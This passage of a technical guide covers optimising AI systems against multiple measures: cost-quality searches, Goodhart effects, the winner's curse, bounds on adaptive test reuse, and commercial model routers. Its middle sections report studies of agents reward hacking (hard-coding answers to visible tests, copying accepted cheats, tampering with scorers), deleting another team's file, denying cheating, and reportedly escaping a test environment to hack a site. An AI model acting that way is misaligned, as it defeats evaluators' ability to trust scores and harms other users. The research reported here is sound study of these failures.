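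Rejecting candidates that break a limit works best when the limit is easy to check. An engineer can calculate a network's parameter count before training it, and the airline can reject models that do not fit in a GPU's memory. Latency under load and accuracy on real tasks are harder to check, because the search has to estimate them from noisy tests.

### Minimising cost at a required quality

These rewards date from a time when searches mostly designed single networks. By 2026, many systems consist of several language models that each handle one step of a task, and engineers search for a model for each step. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, state the objective for such a system as

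minimise average cost, subject to average quality ≥ (1 − ε) × reference quality.

The reference is an expensive version of the system, and ε is the share of its quality that the user is willing to lose. Users can choose ε more easily than an exponent such as −0.07 because ε has a direct meaning. With ε = 0.01, the cheaper system must keep at least 99% of the reference's quality.

Huang and colleagues tested their search on three data-processing tasks, using 23 models and systems of three to five steps. The largest had about 6.4 million possible combinations. For each combination, the search keeps a range in which its true average cost probably lies, and another for its quality. It then repeats these steps:

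1. It picks the combination with the lowest plausible cost among those that could still meet the quality requirement.
2. It tests that combination on one query at a time and narrows both ranges.
3. It drops the combination as soon as even the optimistic end of its quality range is too low, or its cost is clearly higher than that of the best combination so far.
4. It accepts the combination as the new best only if the pessimistic end of its quality range meets the requirement and the upper end of its cost range is no higher than the current best's.

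In one task, the search ruled out 79% of the combinations it tried within the first 40 of 156 queries. The combinations it returned cost 2% to 5% as much as using GPT-5.2 at every step. They also scored higher than the reference on new queries, for example 0.41 against 0.34 on writing database queries.

This objective favours the cheapest combination that passes and gives no credit for quality above the requirement. On new queries in the data-transformation task, SCOPE's choice scored 0.39, while a combination that random search found scored 0.51. SCOPE's choice was the better answer to the stated problem because it cost less than half as much. But the saving was only about 0.03 cents per query, which many users would gladly pay for the higher score.

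### Candidates that use up the whole limit

Slower models are often more accurate, so a search for accuracy under a latency limit tends to end just below the limit. A search for low cost under a quality requirement tends to end just above the requirement. The designer may have meant either threshold as the worst acceptable case, but the search makes it the normal case. A slightly busier server can then push latency over the limit, or slightly harder questions can push quality below the requirement.

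Measurement noise makes this worse. If the airline's latency test has a typical error of 0.1 seconds, an assistant with a true latency of 3.05 seconds will pass a three-second limit about 31% of the time. If that assistant is more accurate than those truly within the limit, the search will choose it whenever it passes.

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a rival method called constrained expected improvement chose combinations very close to the quality requirement. On new data-transformation queries, its choice scored 0.34 against the reference's 0.37, a loss of 8% when the user had allowed 1%. Huang and colleagues attribute SCOPE's better results to the margin it leaves by accepting a combination only when confidence in its quality is high. That explanation is plausible but not certain, because random search also stayed above the reference on all three tasks without a deliberate margin.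 A margin still offers protection and sacrifices little. For example, if customers need replies within three seconds, the airline could set the search's limit at 2.7.

### Averages that hide the worst cases

SCOPE limits only the average quality, which barely registers losses in small groups such as the airline's Portuguese speakers. If the reference assistant solves 80% of cases in every language and ε is 0.01, the requirement is 79.2%. A cheaper assistant can solve only 40% of the Portuguese conversations, which make up 2% of the total, match the reference on all the others and still pass:

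0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 40% = 79.2%.

A search for the lowest cost will find this saving if a model without much Portuguese is cheaper.

Average cost has the same weakness. If 99 requests cost one cent each and the hundredth costs $1.01 because the assistant keeps repeating the same tool call, the average is exactly the two cents the airline allows. A percentile limit is stricter than an average, but the airline's 95th-percentile limit still doesn't restrict the slowest 5% of requests, which could each take a minute.

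The airline can add separate limits for Portuguese conversations, 99th-percentile latency and the cost of any single request. But each limit needs enough data to check it, and a test of 200 conversations would contain about four in Portuguese. Huang and colleagues leave searches with several such constraints to future work.

### Returning the whole Pareto front

A search can also return the whole Pareto front and let people choose afterwards. Karl and colleagues recommend this because people find it hard to set weights or limits before they know what is possible. The airline might accept a three-second wait once it sees that this raises accuracy from 64% to 78%.

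The front contains all four assistants in the example. It includes C, which cannot be found with any weighted sum, but also A, which cannot change a booking and is there because no other assistant is faster. A candidate that exploits a flaw in one measure can always reach the front by scoring best on that measure, so someone has to inspect the candidates before choosing one.

Fronts also grow quickly as designers add measures. If the measures were statistically independent, the front for the airline's 576 candidates would contain on average about 7 assistants with two measures, 25 with three and 62 with four. Few people will examine 62 assistants closely, and a manager who sorts them by accuracy is again using a single objective.

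The search for a front often needs a single score as well. A common one is the *hypervolume*, the size of the region of possible results that some candidate on the front matches or beats on every measure, up to a chosen worst point. The hypervolume depends on how each measure is scaled, so measuring latency in milliseconds and accuracy as a fraction can make the search favour one over the other. Karl and colleagues therefore recommend rescaling every measure to run from 0 to 1. They note that many papers on this kind of search ignore the issue or handle it without explanation.

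### What happens to qualities the formula omits

All these methods can trade off only what the designer has included in the objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens to the attributes left out. In its model, a designer cares about several attributes of the world but gives the optimiser an objective that includes only some of them. The designer always prefers more of each attribute, and all attributes draw on one limited resource.

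Their main example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The four values share a budget, in that their squares can add up to at most 100. The objective mentions only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the system starts with low revenue, and no value can fall below zero:

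| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises at every step, but the true value, the sum of all four attributes, rises at first and then falls below its starting point.

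The paper's first theorem explains the last row. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could take more of the resource from an omitted attribute and use it to raise the objective.

The loss may still be small, and the example ends only slightly below where it began. By the second theorem, the loss can be arbitrarily large if two further conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, as is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

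An AI system has shared resources too, such as memory, computing time and the three seconds the airline allows for a reply. An assistant can use part of that time to check the airline's policy or confirm a change with the customer. If the tests don't measure the benefit of these steps, a search that rewards speed will tend to remove them.

The theorems describe optimisation that continues without end, but the airline's search picks from 576 candidates, so no omitted quality can fall below the lowest level found among them. The attributes also compete only when the resource is fully used. A more efficient program can make an assistant faster and cheaper without worsening its other qualities.

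Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report another objection. The philosopher Neth finds the result insightful but too narrow, because it covers objectives that leave an attribute out entirely but not simpler versions of the designer's values that still respond to every attribute. Cross and colleagues find a condition under which some objectives of this second kind are also disastrous.

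Their results show that some objectives that pass a given check are harmful, but not that designers are likely to write one. In one example, an objective for a railway junction matches the designers' judgement of three of the four switch settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. Few designers would deploy this objective after looking at its four values, but with many switches, nobody could look at every setting.

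Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can typically correct the objective. They consider it unclear whether scenarios like the one in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* are easy to avoid. In their model, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe, but limiting its capability to the right degree produces valuable results. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) likewise describes some cases where the true goal keeps improving as the proxy rises and others where the true goal falls to its minimum.

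Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also conclude from their model that the designer can update the objective as conditions change. In the first row of the table, a small amount of the resource adds seven times as much value when it goes to revenue or engagement quality as when it goes to diversity or well-being, so the objective is good at that point. In the third row, it adds the same value in all four uses, so the designer should stop optimising or change the objective.

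The designer can also require the omitted attributes to stay at their current levels, so that gains on the objective are real gains. The airline could reject any assistant that makes more failed tool calls than the current one, which would have ruled out the 4-bit agents whose errors rose while their scores barely changed. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard to do when many attributes are omitted and the designer does not know them all.

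## How selection widens the gap between score and aim

Even if an objective includes everything the airline cares about, the airline has to rely on measured scores. Before a search, its test may be as likely to score an assistant too low as too high. But the search picks the assistant with the highest score, and that score is probably too high. Stronger selection pressure tends to make this error larger.

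### Luck alone

Suppose a search compares 100 candidates of exactly the same quality. Each would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and each takes a test of 400 random questions. The standard error of one score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02,

or two percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores lies, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The search can therefore expect its winner to score about 85%, although the winner will answer only 80% of new questions correctly. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

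| Candidates | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score, 400 questions | 80% | 83.1% | 85.0% | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| Expected best score, 1,600 questions | 80% | 81.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% | 83.9% |

Testing more candidates increases the excess in the best score, but each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Using four times as many questions halves the excess. Luck matters more in the airline's test because it has only 200 conversations. If all 576 assistants had a true success rate of 70%, the best score would still be about 80% on average.

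These figures assume that luck affects each candidate's score independently. In practice, candidates usually take the same test and fail many of the same hard questions, so their scores rise and fall together and luck creates smaller differences between them.

Real candidates also differ in quality, which makes selection worthwhile. If V is the variance of true accuracy between candidates and E is the variance of the noise, then for normally distributed values

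expected true accuracy = mean + V / (V + E) × (score − mean).

Suppose the candidates' true accuracies average 80% with a standard deviation of two points, and the noise in their scores has the same standard deviation. The best of 100 scores will be about 87%. Half of its lead over the average is real, so the winner's true accuracy is about 83.5%, and its score is about 3.5 points too high. With more candidates, both the real gain and the overstatement grow. Random noise inflates the winning score but doesn't make selection worse than picking at random, and a fresh test of the winner removes the inflation.

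### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Luck is one case of the first of four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) describe in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because selecting for a proxy also selects for whatever separates it from the aim. The difference can be noise or a consistent bias. If the airline's judge model gives higher marks to conversations that end politely, the winner will probably owe part of its score to politeness rather than competence. Testing it on new conversations would not reveal this if the same judge marked them.

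*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship between score and aim holds for ordinary candidates but fails for extreme ones. Suppose that, among ordinary assistants, those that make fewer forbidden changes to bookings also solve more cases, because both depend on understanding the policy. An assistant without booking tools makes no forbidden changes, but it cannot help anyone who needs a booking changed.

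In *causal* Goodhart, the search raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the aim. For example, a search that rewards policy look-ups can find an assistant that opens the same page ten times.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone else has a goal that gives them a reason to raise the score. Suppose airlines compare models on a public set of customer-service conversations. A company that sells one of the six models has a reason to train it on those conversations, which raises its score without improving its service to real customers by as much.

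An automated search has no interests of its own, so gaming by a simple search is usually extremal or causal. The boundary is less clear when the optimiser is a language model, which can read the scoring code and work out what would pass. More test data reduces random noise but does little against the other three mechanisms.

### Hackable proxies

Could a proxy be safe no matter how hard a search optimised it? Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Each of the airline's assistants is a policy. Let P(a) be the expected proxy score of policy a, and J(a) its expected value by the true aim. The proxy is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two, a and b, for which

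P(a) > P(b) and J(a) < J(b).

A proxy is unhackable on a set if the set contains no pair, a and b, for which replacing b with a would raise the proxy score and lower performance on the aim.

Their main result covers the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random. On this set, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every pair exactly as the aim does, or if either the proxy or the aim gives every policy the same value. The airline can see why from three assistants and a router:

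| System | Test score | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 50% |
| Y | 60% | 80% |
| Z | 90% | 90% |
| Router that picks X or Z at random | 70% | 70% |

The test ranks X, Y and Z correctly, so it is unhackable on those three. But the router scores higher than Y on the test while solving fewer real cases. Mixing policies averages their scores, and unless the proxy and the aim rank every possible mixture the same way, some change will raise one and lower the other.

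The result is less strict for a finite set such as the airline's 576 assistants. Skalse and colleagues show that such a set always has unhackable pairs of proxy and aim besides the trivial cases above. A proxy that simplifies the aim, by treating some assistants as equal without reversing the order of any pair, exists only under conditions that the paper sets out. The airline would also need to know the true ranking to confirm that a given proxy is unhackable.

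*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem as proof that almost no proxy is unhackable. That is right, but a hackable proxy may do little harm. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of a single pair of policies, even if the difference between them is tiny or both are so bad that no search would keep them. The theorem doesn't predict how often a search will reach such a pair or how much true performance will be lost when it does.

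### Reusing the same test

The winner's-curse calculation applies to a list of candidates fixed before the test. Most automated searches instead use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so later candidates contain information about the test. This *adaptive reuse* of a test can inflate scores much faster than trying a fixed list.

An artificial example, adapted from a proof by Gallego, shows how little feedback is needed. Suppose the airline's customers come in equal numbers from 100 cities, and a test contains 400 random conversations. An assistant normally solves 70% of cases. The optimiser can raise this to 90% for a chosen city, but only by lowering it to 50% for another.

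The optimiser first proposes an assistant that favours city 1 over city 2. The only feedback is whether this assistant scores higher than the original. Ignoring other noise, the new assistant scores higher if the test happens to contain more customers from city 1. The optimiser repeats this for the other 49 pairs, then builds an assistant that favours the winning city in each pair.

This assistant favours half the cities and neglects the other half, so it still solves 70% of real cases. It scores about 75.5% on the test because the cities it favours happen to be more common there. The optimiser has read none of the conversations and received only 50 yes-or-no answers. But it used those answers to select one assistant out of 2⁵⁰ (about a thousand trillion), so luck contributes much more to the score than it would in a search over 50 fixed candidates.

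Programs can exploit any detail that lets them recognise the test. For example, Gallego found language models writing GPU code that branched on the tested input sizes.

### Gallego's bound

The same reasoning gives a limit on how far a score can be inflated. An optimiser that receives k bits of feedback can propose at most about 2ᵏ⁺¹ different candidates, counting every set of answers it might receive. This list of candidates does not depend on which cases the test contains, so ordinary sampling theory applies to each one. The best of M scores exceeds the average by roughly √(ln M) standard errors, up to a constant, so with M = 2ᵏ⁺¹ the possible inflation grows with √k.

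Gallego's bound states that, with probability at least 1 − β, the true score is no more than r below the measured score, where

r = B × √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N ).

N is the number of test configurations, such as input sizes for a GPU program. B is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs that one configuration can give, and β is the chance of error the engineer accepts. When k is large, r grows with √(k/N).

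Take ten rounds in which the optimiser learns only whether its new program beat the old one. Then k = 10. With three configurations and β = 5%,

r = B × √( (11 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 6 ) = 1.33 B.

No score can be wrong by more than B, so this result adds no guarantee about the score's accuracy. The engineer would need about 530 configurations to guarantee that the score is accurate to within a tenth of the range.

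Real searches usually return more than one bit. Gallego's search returned a 64-bit number for each of the three configurations in each round, or 1,920 bits over ten rounds.

| Feedback over ten rounds | Bits | r with 3 configurations | Configurations needed for r = 0.1 B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better or not | 10 | 1.33 B | about 530 |
| Full measurements | 1,920 | 14.9 B | about 67,000 |

The last figure holds only if the feedback stays at 1,920 bits. If the optimiser received a separate number for each added configuration, k would grow in proportion to N, and r would stay near 15 B no matter how large the test became.

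Adaptive reuse also widens the margin in the airline's case. For a fixed list of 576 assistants and 200 conversations, the standard version of this argument gives a margin of about 15 percentage points. If a search instead proposed 576 assistants one at a time and learned after each whether it was an improvement, the margin would be just over 100 points.

The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The test configurations are independent random draws from the same distribution as real use. Engineers who choose three convenient sizes by hand do not meet this condition.
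- The optimiser learns about the test only through the feedback that k counts. A model that saw the test during training, or in the task description, has received more.
- Payoffs have a known range, and the search returns a candidate that it tested or the one it started with.

It is also a worst-case guarantee, covering every possible optimiser, including one that uses each bit as efficiently as possible to exploit the test. When r is large, the score is therefore not guaranteed to be accurate, but it is not necessarily badly wrong.

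Gallego proved as well that no guarantee can be much tighter in general. An optimiser that receives m/2 one-bit answers can build a program whose measured score exceeds its true score by at least

(s / 8) × √(m / N)

on average. Here m is the number of groups into which a program can sort the test cases, and s is how much better or worse it can do on any group. In the city example, m is 100 and s is 20 points, so the formula guarantees an inflation of at least 1.25 points, and the actual figure is about 5.5. This second result requires equally common groups, at least four test cases per group on average, and programs that can recognise the groups. If real inputs vary so much that no particular value is likely to recur, a program gains almost nothing by recognising individual values. Gallego checked these proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step, taking two classical inequalities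 as given.

### Longer searches

The theory shows what selection can do in the worst case, and several experiments from 2026 measured what it does in practice. The SpecBench team at Weco AI first studied this in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR. Three language models rewrote code for 100 steps while a search kept the versions with the best scores. The team ran each combination of model, set-up and task three times.

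One set of tasks came from KernelBench, a collection of GPU programming problems. The proxy was how much faster a kernel ran by itself, and the true objective was how fast a whole model could be trained using that kernel. The other set was ten optimisation problems from ALE-Bench, such as packing and scheduling. The proxy for these was the score on a few test cases, and the true objective was the score on the full hidden set.

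The proxy improved without a real improvement in 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench ones. The paper calls all of these reward hacking, but some probably had innocent causes. A faster kernel may not speed up training if other operations take most of the time. The paper also counts any measured speedup above 1.0 as a proxy gain, even if it comes from timing noise. Among 100 kernels no faster than the original, at least one will almost certainly appear faster by chance.

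On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a proxy gain and the share with a real gain widened from 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps to 57.8 points after 100. The abstract gives these figures as rates of reward hacking. Part of the widening would occur without any gaming, because a longer search finds proxy gains on more tasks, but most of the additional proxy gains did not carry over to training.

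The team also tried self-critique. At certain points, the model reviewed the search history, including code changes and scores, and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. The search added any warning to later prompts. The table shows how often the proxy improved without a real gain.

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
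| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement in the proxy | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped on KernelBench, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so chance may explain some of these differences. Reviewing every improvement had the best result on KernelBench and the worst on ALE-Bench. Self-critique also did not change the score used for selection, so the search still kept whichever candidate scored highest.

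SpecBench, by Zhao and colleagues, uses larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees tests that check one feature at a time, while hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the specification requires. SpecBench measures hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

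More steps did not close this gap, and the largest gaps often grew. In one run, the agent had to write a C compiler. An early candidate was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search chose a later candidate that recognised the visible test programs and looked up the stored answers in a table. This candidate passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

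Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. In one database program, the grouping code could not find columns that another part had added. Weaker models had larger gaps, although they passed almost as many visible tests as stronger ones. The gap therefore reflects limited skill as well as gaming, but both mislead a search that uses only the visible tests.

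More selection does not always lead to more gaming. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a search over the code of a research agent. Each version optimised programs against public scores, as in the earlier experiments, but the search chose between versions by how well their final programs did on private data that the agents never saw. A version that merely exploited the public scores would therefore do badly.

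Over eight days, this search tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The team then tested the agents on GPU kernel tasks, which the search had not used for selection. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

The outer search also reused its private scores 99 times, which would count as a large amount of feedback under Gallego's bound. Yet the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, so any inflation in those scores did not cancel the real gains. The fall in hacking may not recur, because it comes from one run and nobody had set it as a goal. Still, this result suggests that the choice of score used for selection can matter more than the length of the search.

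### Training and reasoning effort

Reinforcement learning is also a search. The model produces many responses to a task, and training changes its weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely. If some of those responses exploit the scoring, the model can learn to exploit scoring in other tasks. This matters to the airline even if its own search is short, because each of the six models has already been trained this way.

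Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models and found 32% to 170% more gaming after reasoning training, which fits this explanation. The increase averaged 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. Since the training relied heavily on mathematics and coding, the models may have learned to game during training and continued to do so afterwards.

But greater ability accounts for some of the change. On the more complicated tasks, the models without reasoning training often made too little progress to have a chance to cheat. The increase was smallest in the pair whose first model had already learned from examples of reasoning.

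*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) provides similar evidence. It gave 13 models tasks that required several tool calls and offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the scoring. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a related model trained without the same reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%.

Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at low and high reasoning effort, and all six gamed more overall at high effort. For three of them, the difference was within the margin of error, and every model gamed less at high effort on at least one task. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with a lot of it. An engineer therefore can't assume that either low or high effort is safer for a particular task.

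### Exposure to other agents

Many searches show a language model the best earlier candidates and ask it to improve them. If one of those candidates cheats, it becomes an example for the next proposal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a related situation with 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test. They could pass it only by writing code that the instructions forbade. Otherwise, they could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

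Agents using the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and teams had no example to follow, 33% of agents still cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't given the sentence. So telling an optimiser how the score works can itself encourage gaming.

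The effect of seeing an accepted cheat varied between models. One accepted cheat in the record raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat in the record still cheated. A similar share, 33%, had cheated with an empty record in the earlier experiment, so it is hard to tell how much seeing the rejected cheat added.

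Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may take acceptance as a sign that cheating is allowed, which would explain why the label matters. The example also shows them a method that works, which would explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats. Both probably contribute, and both would apply to a search that shows a model its highest-scoring programs, although Vaid did not test such a search.

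The habit carried over to a new problem when the agent stayed in the same conversation. With an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on what remains in the agent's context.

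Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

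Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had the same kind of fault. The results show how easily cheating can spread once it starts, but not how often it would start in ordinary work.

### The newest models

In December 2026, news reports such as *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) described new models from OpenAI and Anthropic as far less likely to cheat than their rivals. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan.

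The tracker's reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated while doing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. Gray Swan tested 20 models and keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

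The table combines Gray Swan's figures with four from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
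| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures compare developers more than they show a trend over time. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Hydrogen came out within a week of each other, with rates of 0.8% and 18.6%. Both Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which may reflect progress at Google, but the models could also differ in size and purpose. The results show that a capable model can have a low rate on ordinary tasks, so gaming does not have to increase with ability.

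Other tests from the same year were less encouraging. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models cheated on cybersecurity tasks in a July study by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and most would not admit it when asked. InternetUA reports that in the same month, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Rankings can also change with the setting. Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

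A low rate of cheating per run matters more in a search than in a single run, because a search runs the agent many times. If each run had a 0.8% chance of cheating, independently of the others, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 runs would be 55%. At 4.1% per run, it would be more than 98%. If the cheat scores higher than the honest attempts, the search will keep it.

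## Choosing models and tools

A router picks a model for each request, so the airline doesn't have to use the same one for every customer. In *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) distinguish routers from *cascades*, which try the cheap model first and call a stronger one only if the first answer looks poor. The choice of model in a cascade is based on an actual answer rather than the query alone, as is usual with a router, but the airline sometimes has to pay for two answers.

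### How a router decides

Many routers predict two things for each model: its chance of answering the query correctly and the cost of its answer. They then choose the model with the highest value of

predicted success − λ × predicted cost,

where λ sets how much accuracy the designer would give up to save money. Suppose each cent counts the same as five percentage points of success.

| Customer's request | Model | Chance of success | Cost | Score |
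|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resend a receipt | Cheap | 95% | 0.5 cents | 92.5 |
| Resend a receipt | Strong | 97% | 4 cents | 77 |
| Rebook a family of five | Cheap | 40% | 0.5 cents | 37.5 |
| Rebook a family of five | Strong | 85% | 4 cents | 65 |

The router gives the receipt to the cheap model and the rebooking to the strong one. If its predictions are accurate, no other rule achieves higher expected accuracy for the same expected cost.

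The hard part is predicting whether a model will answer a query well. Some routers check how each model did on the most similar past queries. Others use a small network trained on records of right and wrong answers, or on people's votes between pairs of answers.

A useful router has to do better than random choice. Suppose a weak model solves 60% of queries for $2 per thousand and a strong one solves 80% for $50. Choosing between them by coin toss for each query solves 70% for $26, so a router that only matches those figures has gained nothing by choosing based on the query.

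### Six commercial routers

In October 2026, Wang, White and colleagues published such a comparison in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*. They tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 queries from 17 benchmarks, which covered eight categories, including coding, mathematics, office work and tool use. They recorded which model each router chose, then ran that model themselves to measure cost and accuracy the same way for every router.

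The baseline chose at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in the proportion that matched the router's average cost. For each router, the table shows the setting that came closest to the baseline.

| Router | Cost per 1,000 queries | Accuracy | Difference from random choice, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 ± 1.8 |
| Nadir | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 ± 1.1 |
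| OpenRouter | $56.62 | 79.8% | −2.0 ± 1.9 |
| Azure | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 ± 1.9 |
| Not Diamond | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 ± 2.2 |
| Orca | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 ± 2.8 |

No router beat random choice in any setting. Only vLLM's router came within the margin of error of random choice, and the researchers had fitted it to training data from the same benchmarks. A random mix of models costing $10 per 1,000 queries solved 81.2% of the queries, more than any router solved at any price.

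The baseline had an advantage because Wang and colleagues already knew how 26 models performed when they chose the two it used. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and 96% cheaper, but a buyer would need a similar test to know that. Some routers also could not yet use Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the researchers compared each router with a random mix of models available to it, five of the 14 settings were within the margin of error of the mix, and the other nine still did worse.

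The routers also had different aims. OpenRouter's picks the models that its users choose most often for a type of task, and vLLM's has no setting for saving money. All the queries were single English messages from benchmarks, so the results may not apply to long conversations or real customers. Wang and colleagues work at Fastino Labs, a company in the field, which may give them a commercial interest in the result, but they report that their own router did not beat random choice.

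They describe four patterns in the routers' choices:

- *Difficulty blindness.* The routers hardly took difficulty into account, which the study measures as the share of the 26 models that failed a query. The correlation between a query's difficulty and the ability of the chosen model never exceeded 0.20, on a scale where 1 means that harder queries always go to stronger models.
- *Length reversal.* Queries that needed longer answers tended to be harder, but in five settings the routers tended to send them to cheaper models.
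- *Semantic matching.* Most routers sent nearly all queries from one benchmark to the same model, whether they were easy or hard.
- *Roster suboptimality.* Most routers chose from many models that cost more than equally accurate alternatives. Orca used 96 different models for the 800 queries.

### Why the hardest queries lose out

Wang and colleagues argue that the usual objective, high accuracy at low cost, rewards the first three patterns. For difficulty, they use the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives the chance that a model of ability θ solves a query of difficulty d as

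σ(θ − d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)).

If the strong model has ability θ₁ and the weak one θ₂, using the strong one raises the chance of success by

gain = σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d).

The table shows this gain for abilities of 2 and 0.

| Difficulty | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model succeeds | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Strong model succeeds | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
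| Gain | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The gain is largest halfway between the two models' abilities, at difficulty 1. It is small for very easy queries because both models succeed, and for very hard ones because both fail. If the strong model's extra cost is worth paying only for a gain of at least 0.10, an accurate router uses that model at difficulties −1, 1 and 3, and sends the easiest queries and those at difficulty 5 to the weak model.

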